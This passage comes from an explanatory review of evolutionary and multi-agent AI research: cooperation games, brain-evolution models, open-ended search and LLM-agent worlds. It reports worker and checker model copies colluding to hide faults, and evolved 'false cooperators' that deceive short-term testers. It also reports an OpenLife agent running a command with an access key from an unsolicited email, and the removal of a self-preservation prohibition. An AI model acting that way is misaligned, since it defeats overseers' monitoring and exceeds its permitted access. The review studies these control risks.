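The models differed greatly, although this may partly reflect how well each one turned its strategies into code. OpenAI's model was the most cooperative of the four, whereas GPT-4o had been the least cooperative in the 2024 experiment. The two experiments used different games, which limits the comparison, but the results give little reason to expect a company's next model to behave like its last. Zúñiga Bolívar also cites a study of hundreds of agents by Willis and colleagues, in which newer models led to worse outcomes for the group.

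### Evolving the rules that agents follow

In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) evolved short lists of written rules, which they call constitutions. Six agents decide how much money to put into a shared pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally, so contributors get back only 25 cents of each dollar they put in, although everyone gains if all contribute. Three "Blue" agents began with rules to contribute generously and punish free-riders, and three "Red" agents with rules to contribute at most 15% and lie about it. A language model then rewrote each side's rules in turn for 30 generations.

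Blue's score rose from 0.37 to 0.78 and Red's from 0.18 to 0.78. The team attributes this to Red learning to contribute enough to avoid punishment. That is plausible, but the designers had made punishment a possible move and included it in Blue's first rules. The published scoring formula also rewards use of the pool and subtracts points for free-riding within a faction, so selection on the score may have favoured cooperation directly.

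The scores don't show how much Red contributed, either. In another run, Red started with a rule never to contribute and was rewarded only for lowering Blue's score. Red's own score reached 0.82, above the formula's apparent maximum of 0.8. A high score is therefore poor evidence that free-riders became cooperators. Each main result also comes from a single run.

A second experiment by the same team gives better evidence of a bias in the language model. On a grid where agents gather resources and attack each other, Red's fitness depended only on harming Blue, and its first rules included nothing productive. When the program tested each new set of rules in two games, Red became effective within five generations, but productive rules gradually returned and its fitness fell from a peak of 0.87 to 0.51. When the program used five games instead, Red remained effective throughout. The language model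 seems to have kept proposing productive behaviour, and selection could remove it only when the scores were accurate enough.

Language models can also change how much they cooperate without evolving. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) put 16 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a grid where they had to eat to survive. The agents completed 11 or 12 trades when food needs were low, 29 when they were moderate and 8 when they were severe. Most agents under severe need soon died. Strategies did not pass from one game to the next, so the changes came from how the pretrained model responded to its situation. Most settings had only one run, so the peak at moderate need might not replicate.

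### Cooperation against outsiders

None of the five conditions depends on how cooperation affects outsiders. Two sellers who keep their prices high at their customers' expense are cooperating in the sense of the prisoner's dilemma, because each could gain by undercutting the other but both earn more if neither does than if both do. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tian in which a language model gave strategic guidance to two market agents, which used the guidance to coordinate their prices. Tumour cells can likewise help each other while harming the body, and *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* applies Nowak's five routes to them.

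The arrangements that help useful cooperation also help collusion, which complicates control. Trading agents that have lasting identities and deal with each other repeatedly can build trust, but they can also enforce a price agreement or cover for each other's mistakes. Suppose developers use copies of one model both to do a job and to check the work, then copy whichever model has the fewest faults reported by its checkers. The worker and the checker have a relatedness of 1, so a variant that overlooks its own copies' faults would leave more copies, unless someone else catches it. Checkers from an unrelated model would remove this advantage, though repeated dealings could still give them a reason to collude.

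Short relationships and anonymous partners make collusion harder, but they also remove the conditions for reciprocity. Vallinder and Hughes leave open how to evolve agents that cooperate when it benefits society and refuse when it does not. The fitness function could subtract outsiders' losses, but people would first have to notice and measure those losses.

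## Whether social life selects for intelligence

Reciprocity takes memory, because an individual that repays help and refuses to help cheats has to keep track of who did what. Getting away with cheating may take even more thought. Many biologists therefore suspect that our ancestors became intelligent mainly to deal with each other. If so, a population of interacting agents might become more intelligent without anyone selecting for intelligence directly.

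### Rivals, partners and large groups

Intelligence needs explaining because brains use a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, and it has tripled in size over the past 2.5 million years. According to the social intelligence hypothesis, the benefits that outweighed this energy use came from dealing with other members of the species. Nicholas Humphrey proposed an influential version of the idea in 1976, and *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (Gavrilets, 2015) reviews the different directions in which others have since developed it.

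Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten emphasised competition within groups. An individual that can deceive others or form alliances against them leaves more offspring, and selection then favours rivals that see through the tricks. They called the result Machiavellian intelligence. Robin Dunbar emphasised the difficulty of holding a large group together. Large groups protect primates from predators, but only if the members can manage many relationships at once. Michael Tomasello and others put more weight on collaboration, which requires partners to share a goal, attend to the same things and communicate.

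As rivals become more intelligent, they become more of a threat, so competition can start an arms race, much like the autocurricula of self-play. When individuals cooperate, they benefit from having intelligent partners, which could make their own intelligence either more valuable or unnecessary.

### Brains, groups and fruit

Dunbar's main evidence was a comparison of primate species. For each species, he divided the size of the neocortex, a part of the brain involved in memory and learning, by the size of the rest of the brain. This ratio rose with the average size of the species' groups but was unrelated to how much fruit the species ate or how far it ranged. Stout (2018) recounts in *History or Science* that the result convinced many sceptics.

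The link between social life and brain size has not held up well in larger samples. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, compared 144 primate species, allowing for body size and shared ancestry. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, but neither group size nor mating system predicted brain size. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien suggests two reasons why fruit might matter. Fruit grows in scattered patches and often has to be peeled or opened, which may demand more thought than eating leaves, and it is a richer food that can better support a large brain.

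Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, used a method that allows for brains adapting slowly after a species changes its way of life. Across 128 species, those with more complex mating systems had larger brains, and those that ate leaves had smaller ones. Mating system, diet and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. Group size had a slightly negative effect. Unlike DeCasien, Grabowski and colleagues think leaf-eaters' brains shrank, perhaps because a large gut uses energy that a brain would need.

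Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of data and statistics. *Whatever you want* (2019) reran earlier analyses while changing one choice at a time. A reported link between fruit and brain size was no longer statistically significant in a larger dataset. In another set of models, the p-value for the number of males in a group ranged from 0.039 to 0.780, depending only on which other factors the model included. (Researchers usually count a result as significant if this value is below 0.05.)

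In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, Dunbar (2026) still defends the link between brain size and group size. He objects that two studies that found no such link tested what limits brain size, not what selects for it. In his account, predators selected for larger groups, larger groups selected for larger brains, and fruit supplied the energy. The objection is reasonable, because if every primate would gain from a larger brain but only fruit-eaters had enough energy to support one, diet would predict brain size even if the whole benefit were social. But larger brains might instead have evolved for finding food and only later allowed primates to live in larger groups. Group size would then correlate with brain size without having caused it.

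Evidence from other animals is also inconclusive. Octopuses and squid have large brains for invertebrates, and *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* attributes differences in brain size between species to their environments. But *Does the Post‐Natal Social Environment Influence Cognitive Development in a Social Gecko?* cites a meta-analysis by Speechley and colleagues that found general support for the social intelligence hypothesis, though most research concerns mammals and birds. Brain size is also only a rough guide to what an animal can do, as *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* notes.

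### Evolving networks that can remember

A simulation can show whether the proposed mechanism works, but not what happened to our ancestors. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, evolved populations of 50 neural networks that played repeated games. A network's inputs were its own and its opponent's payoff from the previous round, and its output was the probability that it would cooperate next. Between input and output, it could have up to ten processing neurons, each with an optional memory neuron that stored the processing neuron's last state. A network with no processing neurons repeated its first move, so it always cooperated or always defected.

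Ten runs used the prisoner's dilemma and ten used the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck.

| Points per round | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only defector | Only cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Snowdrift game | 5 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

In each generation, every network played every other. Its fitness was its average payoff per round minus a penalty for its number of neurons. Networks with higher fitness were more likely to reproduce, and mutations changed their offspring's connections or added or removed neurons. Each run lasted 50,000 generations, and the team simulated 50 million networks in all. They measured selection for size as the covariance between fitness and the number of neurons, which is the selection term of the Price equation.

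Extra neurons could spread only if they improved a network's play enough to outweigh the penalty for having them. They can't do that if all networks always defect or all always cooperate, because there is nothing useful to remember about an opponent. They help most in a mixed population, where a network gains by cooperating with some opponents and not with others.

Consistent with this, selection for larger networks was strongest as cooperation rose above the level it would settle at in single encounters. That level is zero in the prisoner's dilemma and 23%, or 11 to 12 players out of 50, in the snowdrift game. Many of the evolved strategies resembled tit-for-tat but took several rounds into account. Others cooperated until the opponent had defected more than once, and from then on always defected. "False cooperators" also evolved, which cooperated at first and then switched to defection.

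Complex strategies in turn selected for other complex strategies that could outcompete them. In the prisoner's dilemma, when at least half of all moves were cooperative, the share of players resembling tit-for-tat had a correlation of 0.55 with selection for larger networks. When fewer moves were cooperative, the correlation was −0.09, and the pressure for larger networks came from strategies that responded to their opponents but mostly defected.

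In the prisoner's dilemma, average cooperation tended to fall as average network size rose (a rank correlation of −0.23), and in the snowdrift game it hardly changed (0.01). In both games, however, cooperation varied over a wider range when networks were larger. Populations with larger networks reached higher peaks of cooperation, but unconditional cooperators then became common, and defectors and harsher strategies spread by exploiting them. Selection for intelligence therefore rose and fell with this cycle.

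### What a neuron count measures

McNally and colleagues used the number of neurons as a stand-in for intelligence, as biologists often do with brains. They say it measures a network's potential for complex behaviour, not how wisely it behaves. Two networks of the same size can play very differently because their connections differ.

More neurons allow more memory and computation, which are useful for many things besides games. But the networks played only one game, with two possible moves, so they gained little intelligence in the sense of doing well in many environments. The simulation also had no food to find or predators to avoid, so neurons were useful only for dealing with other networks. It shows that social life can select for larger brains, but not that social life matters more than other pressures.

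### What a brain has to earn

*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) compares social and other pressures in one model. It follows a population of females whose bodies consist of brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. The brain learns and stores skills, which bring in energy for growth, upkeep and offspring. Evolution adjusts how much energy each tissue gets at each age. The figures for the brain's energy use come from measurements on real people.

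A female in the model can obtain energy in four ways: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another individual, or with a partner against another pair. González-Forero and Gardner varied the proportions, and the mix that best reproduced human adults was about 60% alone against nature, 30% with a partner against nature, 10% with a partner against another pair, and none against another individual. This mix produced an adult brain of 1.28 kg, close to the observed 1.31 kg.

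The percentages describe the challenges people faced, not how much each kind contributed to brain size. Yeager confuses the two in *What Made Human Brains So Big?*, attributing about 60% of the increase in brain size to the environment. In the best-fitting model, social challenges made the brain smaller than it would otherwise have been.

Cooperation favors smaller brains because an individual can rely on a partner's skills and save the energy its own would require. González-Forero and Gardner point out that among mole rats, the most cooperative breeder, the naked mole rat, has the smallest brain for its size. In competition, a rival's learning cancels out an individual's own. When rivals are clever enough, a larger brain no longer brings in enough energy to sustain itself, and it is better to stop growing and reproduce early. In some versions of the model, arms races between groups ended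 with brain size cycling or collapsing. McElreath (2018) explains in *Sizing up human brain evolution* that nature does not get harder as people get better at dealing with it, so skills for dealing with nature keep more of their value.

McElreath admired the method but had reservations about the result. The model leaves out culture, some of its predictions depend on details such as how skill affects reproduction, and it applies only to humans. Leaving out culture could matter because human-sized brains appeared in the model only when further learning remained useful at high levels of skill, and González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have made this possible by giving the young more to learn from others. If that is right, ecological problems selected for large brains because people could learn the solutions from each other. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) model a closely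 related idea in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*.

Another limitation of the metabolic model helps explain why its results differ so much from those of the evolving networks. Its individuals differ only in how they grow, so they can't abandon a partner who contributes little, whereas McNally and colleagues' networks could stop helping an opponent that took advantage of them. Each individual also uses a single stock of skill to deal with both nature and people, so the model leaves out the work of keeping track of relationships, which is the basis of Dunbar's hypothesis. The model therefore gives good reason to doubt that cooperation always selects for larger brains, but it doesn't test the case in which cooperation depends on judging one's partners.

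### Could the large brain be a by-product?

González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, changed the interpretation again by following the brain's evolution step by step instead of calculating only its endpoint. Brains still evolved to human size, but selection acted only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs, and not directly on brain size. Under a difficult environment and what looks like accumulating culture, the same mutations tended to increase both follicle number and brain size. The large brain was therefore a correlated response, a change in one trait caused by selection on another trait linked to it.

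*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) argues that the large human brain was a by-product of selection for more follicles, but "by-product" suggests more than the model can show. The model keeps the chance of survival constant and makes fertility proportional to the number of follicles, so no other trait could have been under direct selection. The brain still contributed to fertility, because its skills brought in the energy that made more follicles possible. Early in the expansion, a larger brain usually increased fitness in this indirect way, although towards the end a slightly smaller one would have given higher fitness.

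The fit to the fossils is also uneven. Only 13 of the model's 26 parameters come from measurements, and the rest were chosen or fitted in earlier work. González-Forero and Gardner had fitted three of these, which set the mix of challenges, to adult brain and body sizes, so the model's close match to those sizes is weak evidence. More impressively, the model also produced a long childhood and an adolescence at about the right ages. But for two early species, *Homo habilis* and *Homo ergaster*, the model's brain size swung up and down in a way that González-Forero and Gómez-Robles consider unrealistic.

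### Conflict between groups

Gavrilets asked what would make individuals better at working together. He did not model brains directly, but gave each individual a collaborative ability, which costs fitness. If all $n$ members of a group make the same effort $x$, their combined effort is worth

$$X = n^{\alpha}x$$

where $\alpha$ is their average collaborative ability. In a group of eight, the combined effort is worth 2.8 times one member's effort if $\alpha$ is 0.5, but 22.6 times if $\alpha$ is 1.5.

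Some groups in the model worked against nature, for instance by hunting, and others competed with neighbouring groups. A hunt needs a certain amount of effort to succeed. If nobody does much, being slightly better at collaborating doesn't help, and selection acts against it because of the cost. In a conflict, a group only has to do better than its rivals, so a small improvement helps even when everyone is bad at collaborating. Under simplifying assumptions, selection then favours some collaborative ability as long as each unit costs less than

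$$\frac{\ln n}{n-1}$$

of an individual's fitness, which is about 30% in groups of eight and 16% in groups of twenty. Gavrilets concludes that the ability probably evolved through conflict first and that people later used it against nature.

In González-Forero and Gardner's metabolic model, by contrast, competition between pairs usually made brains smaller. One likely reason for the difference is that a whole group in Gavrilets's model can die out if it loses, and the offspring of more successful groups replace it, which is a strong form of group selection. Pairs in the metabolic model compete only for energy. How much fighting between groups contributed to human brain growth therefore depends partly on how often defeat destroyed a group.

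### Starting among relatives

Cooperation also has to begin before anyone can be selected for doing it well. dos Santos and West (2018), in *The coevolution of cooperation and cognition in humans*, propose that it began among relatives. In their model, each contribution costs the giver $c$ and produces a benefit $b$, which all $n$ group members share equally. Selection favours contributing if

$$\frac{b}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r] > c$$

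where $r$ is the relatedness between members. Suppose a group of 15 hunts together, with a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1. The giver gets back only 0.033, so cooperation needs a relatedness above 1/7. Now suppose that better cognition raises the benefit of each contribution to 3. The giver's own share is then 0.2, twice the cost, and contributing pays even among strangers.

Halfway through their simulations, dos Santos and West cut relatedness to 1/100. Cooperation survived where cognition had made it productive enough, but defectors took over when there was no cognition. This is a plausible account of how people came to cooperate in groups of mostly unrelated people, but it assumes that cognition makes cooperation more productive, which is part of what needs explaining.

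Cognition can also spread because it helps individuals exploit others. When dos Santos and West modeled clever individuals who could take more than their share, cognition could spread even among non-relatives, provided that enough of them were already cooperating. Relatedness then sometimes hindered its spread, because those exploited were relatives. McNally and colleagues suggest that close kinship could also hinder intelligence because, if everyone helps unconditionally, nobody needs to judge whom to help. Ants and bees fit this pattern, since they cooperate closely with limited cognition.

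### Which pressures, and what carries over to AI

The evidence doesn't support a single cause. The need for energy is the best established influence on brain size, although researchers disagree about whether finding food also selected for intelligence. The case for group size itself is weak. Social life can probably select for intelligence when partners vary, meet repeatedly and can respond to how others treat them. It may select against intelligence when individuals can rely on their partners' skills. Culture may be what made human brains unusual, but the metabolic model includes it only indirectly.

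None of these models involves modern AI agents, so applying their results to AI is conjecture. The mix of 60% ecological and 40% social challenges almost certainly doesn't apply, because it depends on how much energy brain tissue requires in a growing human. Developers usually choose a neural network's size before training it, and the network doesn't have to obtain its own energy. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles note that larger artificial networks of the same design tend to perform better, but a game in which extra neurons help a network of twenty neurons may do little to improve a model with billions of parameters.

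The problem of relying on partners seems more likely to apply. If a program copies or deletes whole teams according to their joint results, a weak agent can survive because its teammates are good. Scoring agents individually would select more strongly for skill but less strongly for helping teammates. Giving agents varied partners that can refuse to cooperate might select for both. Even then, agents might only get better at the game they play, as largely happened in hide-and-seek.

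More intelligence of this kind could also make agents harder to control. McNally and colleagues' false cooperators had at most twenty neurons, and nobody designed them to deceive. A tester who watched only the first few rounds would have mistaken them for real cooperators.

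## Evolution without a fixed goal

Most of the experiments so far had a fixed goal, such as winning a game or solving puzzles, and progress stopped when the agents could do no better at it. Life on Earth has no such goal, yet it has kept producing new forms for billions of years. Researchers use the term open-ended evolution for evolution that keeps producing new and more complex forms. Some of them think it is also the best way to reach certain distant goals, because rewarding such a goal directly can prevent evolution from reaching it.

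### Why a distant goal can be a bad guide

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested this with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for space. In the system, called Avida, organisms that could perform logic functions ran faster and so left more offspring. Their only built-in logic operation was NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. The hardest function, EQU, compares two numbers digit by digit and takes at least five NANDs. A function that needs $n$ NANDs multiplied an organism's speed by $2^n$, which is 2 for the simplest functions and 32 for EQU.

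EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the team rewarded all nine functions, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only EQU. Without the smaller rewards, an organism that had most of what EQU required had no advantage over one that had none of it, much as 19 correct switches gave no more advantage than none in Hinton and Nowlan's model. Lenski and colleagues also found that the first organisms to perform a complex function differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, and that no particular intermediate function was essential.

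The experimenters knew which simpler functions would help, because they understood EQU. When nobody knows how to reach a goal, the useful steps may look nothing like the goal. The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman give the example of vacuum tubes, which made the first electronic computers possible even though the tubes' inventors were not trying to build a computer.

### Rewarding novelty

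Lehman and Stanley's solution, called novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards behaviour that differs from what the search has already seen. Suppose a simulated robot has to find its way out of a maze. If the score is its distance from the exit, selection may drive the population into a dead end right next to the exit, and every way out of the dead end lowers the score. Novelty search instead records where each robot finishes and calculates

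$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

where $x$ is the robot's finishing point and $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest finishing points of other robots, past or present. The robots with the highest $\rho$ reproduce, and the program stores the most novel finishing points in an archive. For example, if earlier robots finished 0, 1 and 2 metres along a corridor and $k$ is 2, a robot that finishes at 5 metres scores 3.5 and one that finishes at 1.5 metres scores 0.5.

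In a hard maze, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while selection for distance to the exit found it in 3 of 40. Novelty search works because there are only so many ways to crash near the start. Once the archive contains them, a robot has to steer better to do anything new. But when Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer wall, robots could do something new just by driving off in different directions, and novelty search lost most of its advantage.

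Quality-diversity methods look for the best example of each kind of behaviour. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015:

1. Choose a few features that describe behaviour, and divide their ranges into a grid of cells.
2. Create some random candidates, score them, and put each one in the cell that matches its behaviour.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random, then copy and mutate its occupant.
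4. Score the offspring and find its cell.
5. If the cell is empty or its occupant has a lower score, the offspring takes the place. Otherwise, discard the offspring.
6. Go back to step 3.

Candidates compete only within their own cell, so a slow hopping robot can survive as long as it is the best hopper, and one of its descendants may be a fast runner. One experiment sorted a six-legged robot's gaits into cells by how much of the time each leg touched the ground. With five levels per leg there were $5^6$ = 15,625 cells, and the search filled about 13,000. When the researchers damaged the robot, it tried gaits from this archive and usually found one that worked within two minutes. Digital Red Queen used a similar grid for its Core War programs.

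MAP-Elites still relies on people to choose the features and the score. It also eventually stops finding improvements, because its grid is finite and each cell ends up with the best candidate the search can find.

### Tierra, a world with no score

In 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated world in which survival was the only test. He placed one self-copying program, 80 instructions long, in a shared memory. When the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, usually the oldest first. Mutations came from copying errors.

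Parasites soon appeared. These programs had only 45 instructions and could not copy themselves, so they ran a neighbour's copying instructions instead. Resistant hosts then evolved, followed by hyperparasites, which took over the processor time of parasites that tried to use their code. Ray had allowed programs to run each other's code, but he had not specified any of these strategies. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) cites these arms races as typical of such worlds.

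Tierra produced many new survival strategies early on, but few later. Short programs copy themselves faster, and programs could exploit only memory, processor time and other programs, so a longer program rarely gained enough to make up for its length. *TerraLingua* (2026), an experiment with language-model agents, argues that older artificial worlds stalled because their environments had too little structure for adaptations to build on each other.

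In 2014, Lisa Soros and Stanley proposed four conditions as necessary for open-ended evolution. Individuals must meet some minimum standard before they can reproduce, new kinds of individual must create new ways of meeting it, individuals must themselves determine how they interact with the world, and their encoding must not limit how complex they can become. Tierra's parasites reproduced in a new way that other programs had made possible, but Tierra produced only a short chain of such opportunities. Nobody has shown that meeting all four conditions is sufficient for open-ended evolution.

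### Evolving the problems too

POET, which Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, evolves problems together with their solvers. Its problems are obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. The program mutates the courses and keeps new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, preferring those that differ most from earlier courses. Each walker trains on its own course with an evolution strategy. From time to time, the program tries walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better on it.

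These transfers can improve a walker even on its original course. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to move with one knee dragging. Its copy on a course with stumps had to learn to stand up, and when the program moved the copy back to flat ground, it was faster than the original. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) write in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that POET's walkers can eventually solve courses that direct training cannot. But the researchers expect POET to plateau once its walkers can cross every terrain that its encoding can describe.

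In 2019, Clune proposed extending the idea to all of AI research. His AI-generating algorithm would search automatically for network designs, learning rules and training environments. He argued that, given enough computing power, learned components of machine learning systems tend to outperform hand-designed ones, so AI produced by such a search may also outperform AI designed by hand. The main objections are that the search would need too much computing power and that environments that lead to general intelligence are hard to find. Language models have since made parts of the proposal easier to carry out. They can identify new problems that look interesting, and in systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine they rewrite agents' code.

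### Open-ended to whom?

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness by what an observer can predict. A system produces a series of artifacts, which could be organisms, programs or research papers. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is open-ended to that observer if it meets two conditions:

$$\text{Novelty:}\quad \forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathrm{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathrm{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

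$$\text{Learnability:}\quad \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathrm{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathrm{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Novelty means that if the observer stops learning, something later in the series will always be harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the series always improves the observer's predictions. A television showing random noise lacks novelty, because once the observer has learned that all patterns are equally likely, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that someone keeps switching to unrelated channels lacks learnability, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

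The answer depends heavily on the observer. The successive versions of a Go program that learns by self-play can be both new and instructive to an expert. An oracle that already knows perfect play would find nothing new in them, and an average player would at some point stop being able to learn from them. Likewise, a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended to an observer who can model all that data. It may still seem open-ended to a person, who cannot remember that much. (Hughes and colleagues accept that retraining on new data, or new material in the prompt, could change this.)

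The definition also admits some very dull systems. Suppose a dot moves one step left or right at random each second. The best guess for its future position is its present one, and the expected squared error is

$$\mathrm{E}[\ell(t,T)] = T-t$$

This grows with $T$ and shrinks with $t$, so the dot meets both conditions. Hughes and colleagues can reply that the observer chooses the measure of error, and that an observer uninterested in the dot's position would choose a different one. But then the definition leaves the observer to decide what counts as interesting, which is the hardest question.

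### Populations of language-model agents

*TerraLingua* placed 20 agents, each run by a language model, on a 50-by-50 grid. They had to find food, lived for at most 100 time steps, and could spend energy to reproduce. Offspring inherited their parent's personality traits with small mutations. Agents could also leave notes for others to read and edit. The team ran eight versions of this world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. In a control version, agents could write notes but not see existing ones. The table gives averages for four versions. The complexity score combines measures such as vocabulary and sentence structure.

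| Version | Steps survived | Notes per agent | Complexity of notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 | 0.68 |
| Existing notes invisible | 2,251 | 3.3 | 0.60 |
| Agents told to be creative | 108 | 9.6 | 0.73 |
| Plentiful food and longer memory | 419 | 3.7 | 0.63 |

Agents told to be creative wrote a lot but neglected to eat and reproduce, so their populations soon died out. In the standard version, notes built on earlier notes in chains that reached an average maximum length of 175. Chains were much shorter in the control, but this is weak evidence that shared writing matters, since agents can't build on notes they can't see. The lower complexity of the control's notes is better evidence.

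Selection among the agents seems to have added little. When the team removed the inherited personality traits, the notes were just as complex (0.68). The agents accumulated a written culture, which did not require genetic evolution.

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents long-term memory, a budget and about twelve weeks of access to the real internet, but assigned them no task. The agents wrote essays, composed music and set up a system for vouching for each other's identity. One sold a book for 5 dollars, the first income any of them earned on its own. None could cover its own running costs, so the team gave them an allowance of 15 dollars a day.

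The team counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. The share of spontaneous messages rose steeply after the researchers deleted an instruction not to pursue self-preservation and told the agents that they were artificial life. The experiment had no control group, and Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this change from behaviour that would have emerged anyway. The agents' undirected writing also became easier to tell apart, but the agents ran on four different models, which may explain some of the difference. Because the agents did not reproduce, the experiment shows what they do without an assigned task, not how they evolve.

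### Language models that reproduce

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) made the models themselves reproduce. Each organism's genome was a text containing a program. Running the program trained a small new network to write out the same text, and the network's mistakes were the mutations. Every organism had the same amount of compute. The first had enough to produce 24 offspring, but only 5.5% of its copies were exact, or about 1.3 of the 24. In a population of 100, selection raised the share of exact copies to 92% within 16 generations, mostly through two mutations.

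An earlier run selected only for speed of reproduction. In one generation, a mutant that hardly trained its network took 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

Hintze also gave one lineage the task of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones, and it reached a perfect solution after 107 steps. The same search without a language model improved about as fast, so the model did not speed up adaptation. Parts of the genome that were not under selection deteriorated. In another lineage, 26 of the 100 facts it carried had mutated after 300 steps.

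Copying a network's parameters directly takes much less computation than training a new network. Hintze evolved 400 populations this way for up to 5,000 generations. Each network output both a solution to the block task and the program that copied and mutated its parameters. Average performance rose only from 50% to between 57 and 60%. Most populations with the highest mutation rate died out, but 12 of them stopped mutating. In each, nearly every organism had turned the instruction that makes mutations into a comment, which the computer skips. An organism that copies itself perfectly has no defective offspring, so its descendants take over the population, leaving no variation for selection to act on.

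### What the models already knew

The agents in *TerraLingua* wrote guides, a wiki, orders to obey a central command and manifestos against it. All of these are familiar from human writing, so the agents did not have to invent them. Another language model scored each note's novelty by comparing it only with earlier notes in the same world, and it gave one run's first note, "Hello, I'm alive!", the highest possible score. The scores therefore can't show how much of the writing was new.

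Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that language models take their concepts from their training data and mostly recombine them. They suggest that a new concept should count as an advance if it shortens descriptions by more than the length of its own definition and makes it possible to solve some problems that were previously out of reach. A concept that takes 50 symbols to define and shortens each of 20 solutions by 10 symbols saves 150 symbols overall. As a test of invention, they imagine a model trained without any mathematics and ask whether it would come up with the idea of number after seeing five apples and seven chairs. The models in these experiments could not take such a test, since they were all trained on text about numbers. They could still produce new results with inherited concepts, because recombining known ideas can also lead to important discoveries.

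Hintze's small networks come closer to excluding human knowledge because they learned only from their own genomes, although a large language model wrote the first genome. What they evolved was far simpler than the institutions in *TerraLingua*. This contrast suggests that much of the richness in the larger models' worlds came from human culture, but the experiments differ in too many ways to say how much.

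### Creativity against control

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that open-ended search is harder to control than ordinary training because people influence its products only indirectly. A researcher can train an accurate classifier by rewarding accuracy, but can only set the conditions of a simulated world and hope that it produces useful intelligence, much as a regulator sets the conditions of an economy. Such interventions can go badly wrong. Breeders who wanted more honey produced "killer bees", and cane toads did great damage in Australia without solving the problem they were brought in for. But breeders also turned wolves into dogs, so the products of open-ended evolution can respond strongly to later selection.

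The conflict between open-endedness and safety may be built into the definition of open-endedness. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, point out that novelty means there will always be future artifacts that today's observer predicts less well. A safety test passed today may therefore be a poor guide to what the system produces later.

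But the novelty condition applies to an observer who has stopped learning. In the example of the moving dot, the expected squared error after 1,000 steps is 1,000 for someone who saw only the start, but someone who is still watching has an error of 1 for the next step, however far the dot has gone. So the definition implies that safety tests go out of date, which is a reason to repeat them, but it does not imply that the next step is unpredictable. Unpredictable artifacts can also be harmless, as new music and new Core War programs can be. Sheth and colleagues accept that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a loss of alignment with human values.

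This reply works only if people can still understand what the system produces. Hughes and colleagues note that a system whose products people can no longer understand has stopped being open-ended to them, and they argue that helping people understand is part of making such a system useful. That is a good design goal, but the definition does not enforce it, because a system can keep running after it no longer counts as open-ended.

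Ecoffet and colleagues suggest ways to measure how much control is possible. Researchers could pause a run, continue it several times with different random numbers, and see how far the outcomes diverge. They could also test whether MAP-Elites can fill a chosen set of cells without finding a good solution for a forbidden set. *TerraLingua* did not restart runs midway, but runs with the same settings still diverged, and the team could trace the differences to particular innovations only afterwards.

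People can sometimes stop a system that they can't predict. Hintze's organisms ran without network access and could write only to their own folders, so a surprising mutant could do little harm. The OpenLife team could also halt any agent, but their agents had internet access. One agent accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who had sent the email.

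## Evolution with language models proposing the changes

A random change to a computer program usually breaks it, so most of the programs tested in a random search fail. A language model trained on a lot of code can propose changes that still run and often make sense. Since 2022 researchers have used such models in place of random mutation, and evolutionary search with these models has produced new mathematical results and agents that improve their own code. It is less clear how much the evolutionary part contributed.

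### When the mutations make sense

*CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents an evolutionary system of the same name and reports the results of its edits on three mathematical problems. A fairly small open model generated the edits. Of the edits meant to refine a good program, 67 to 83% produced a program that ran, and 16 to 28% produced one that scored higher than its parent. By contrast, when Dailey and colleagues added random noise to language models, every mutant scored worse than its parent for most of a run.

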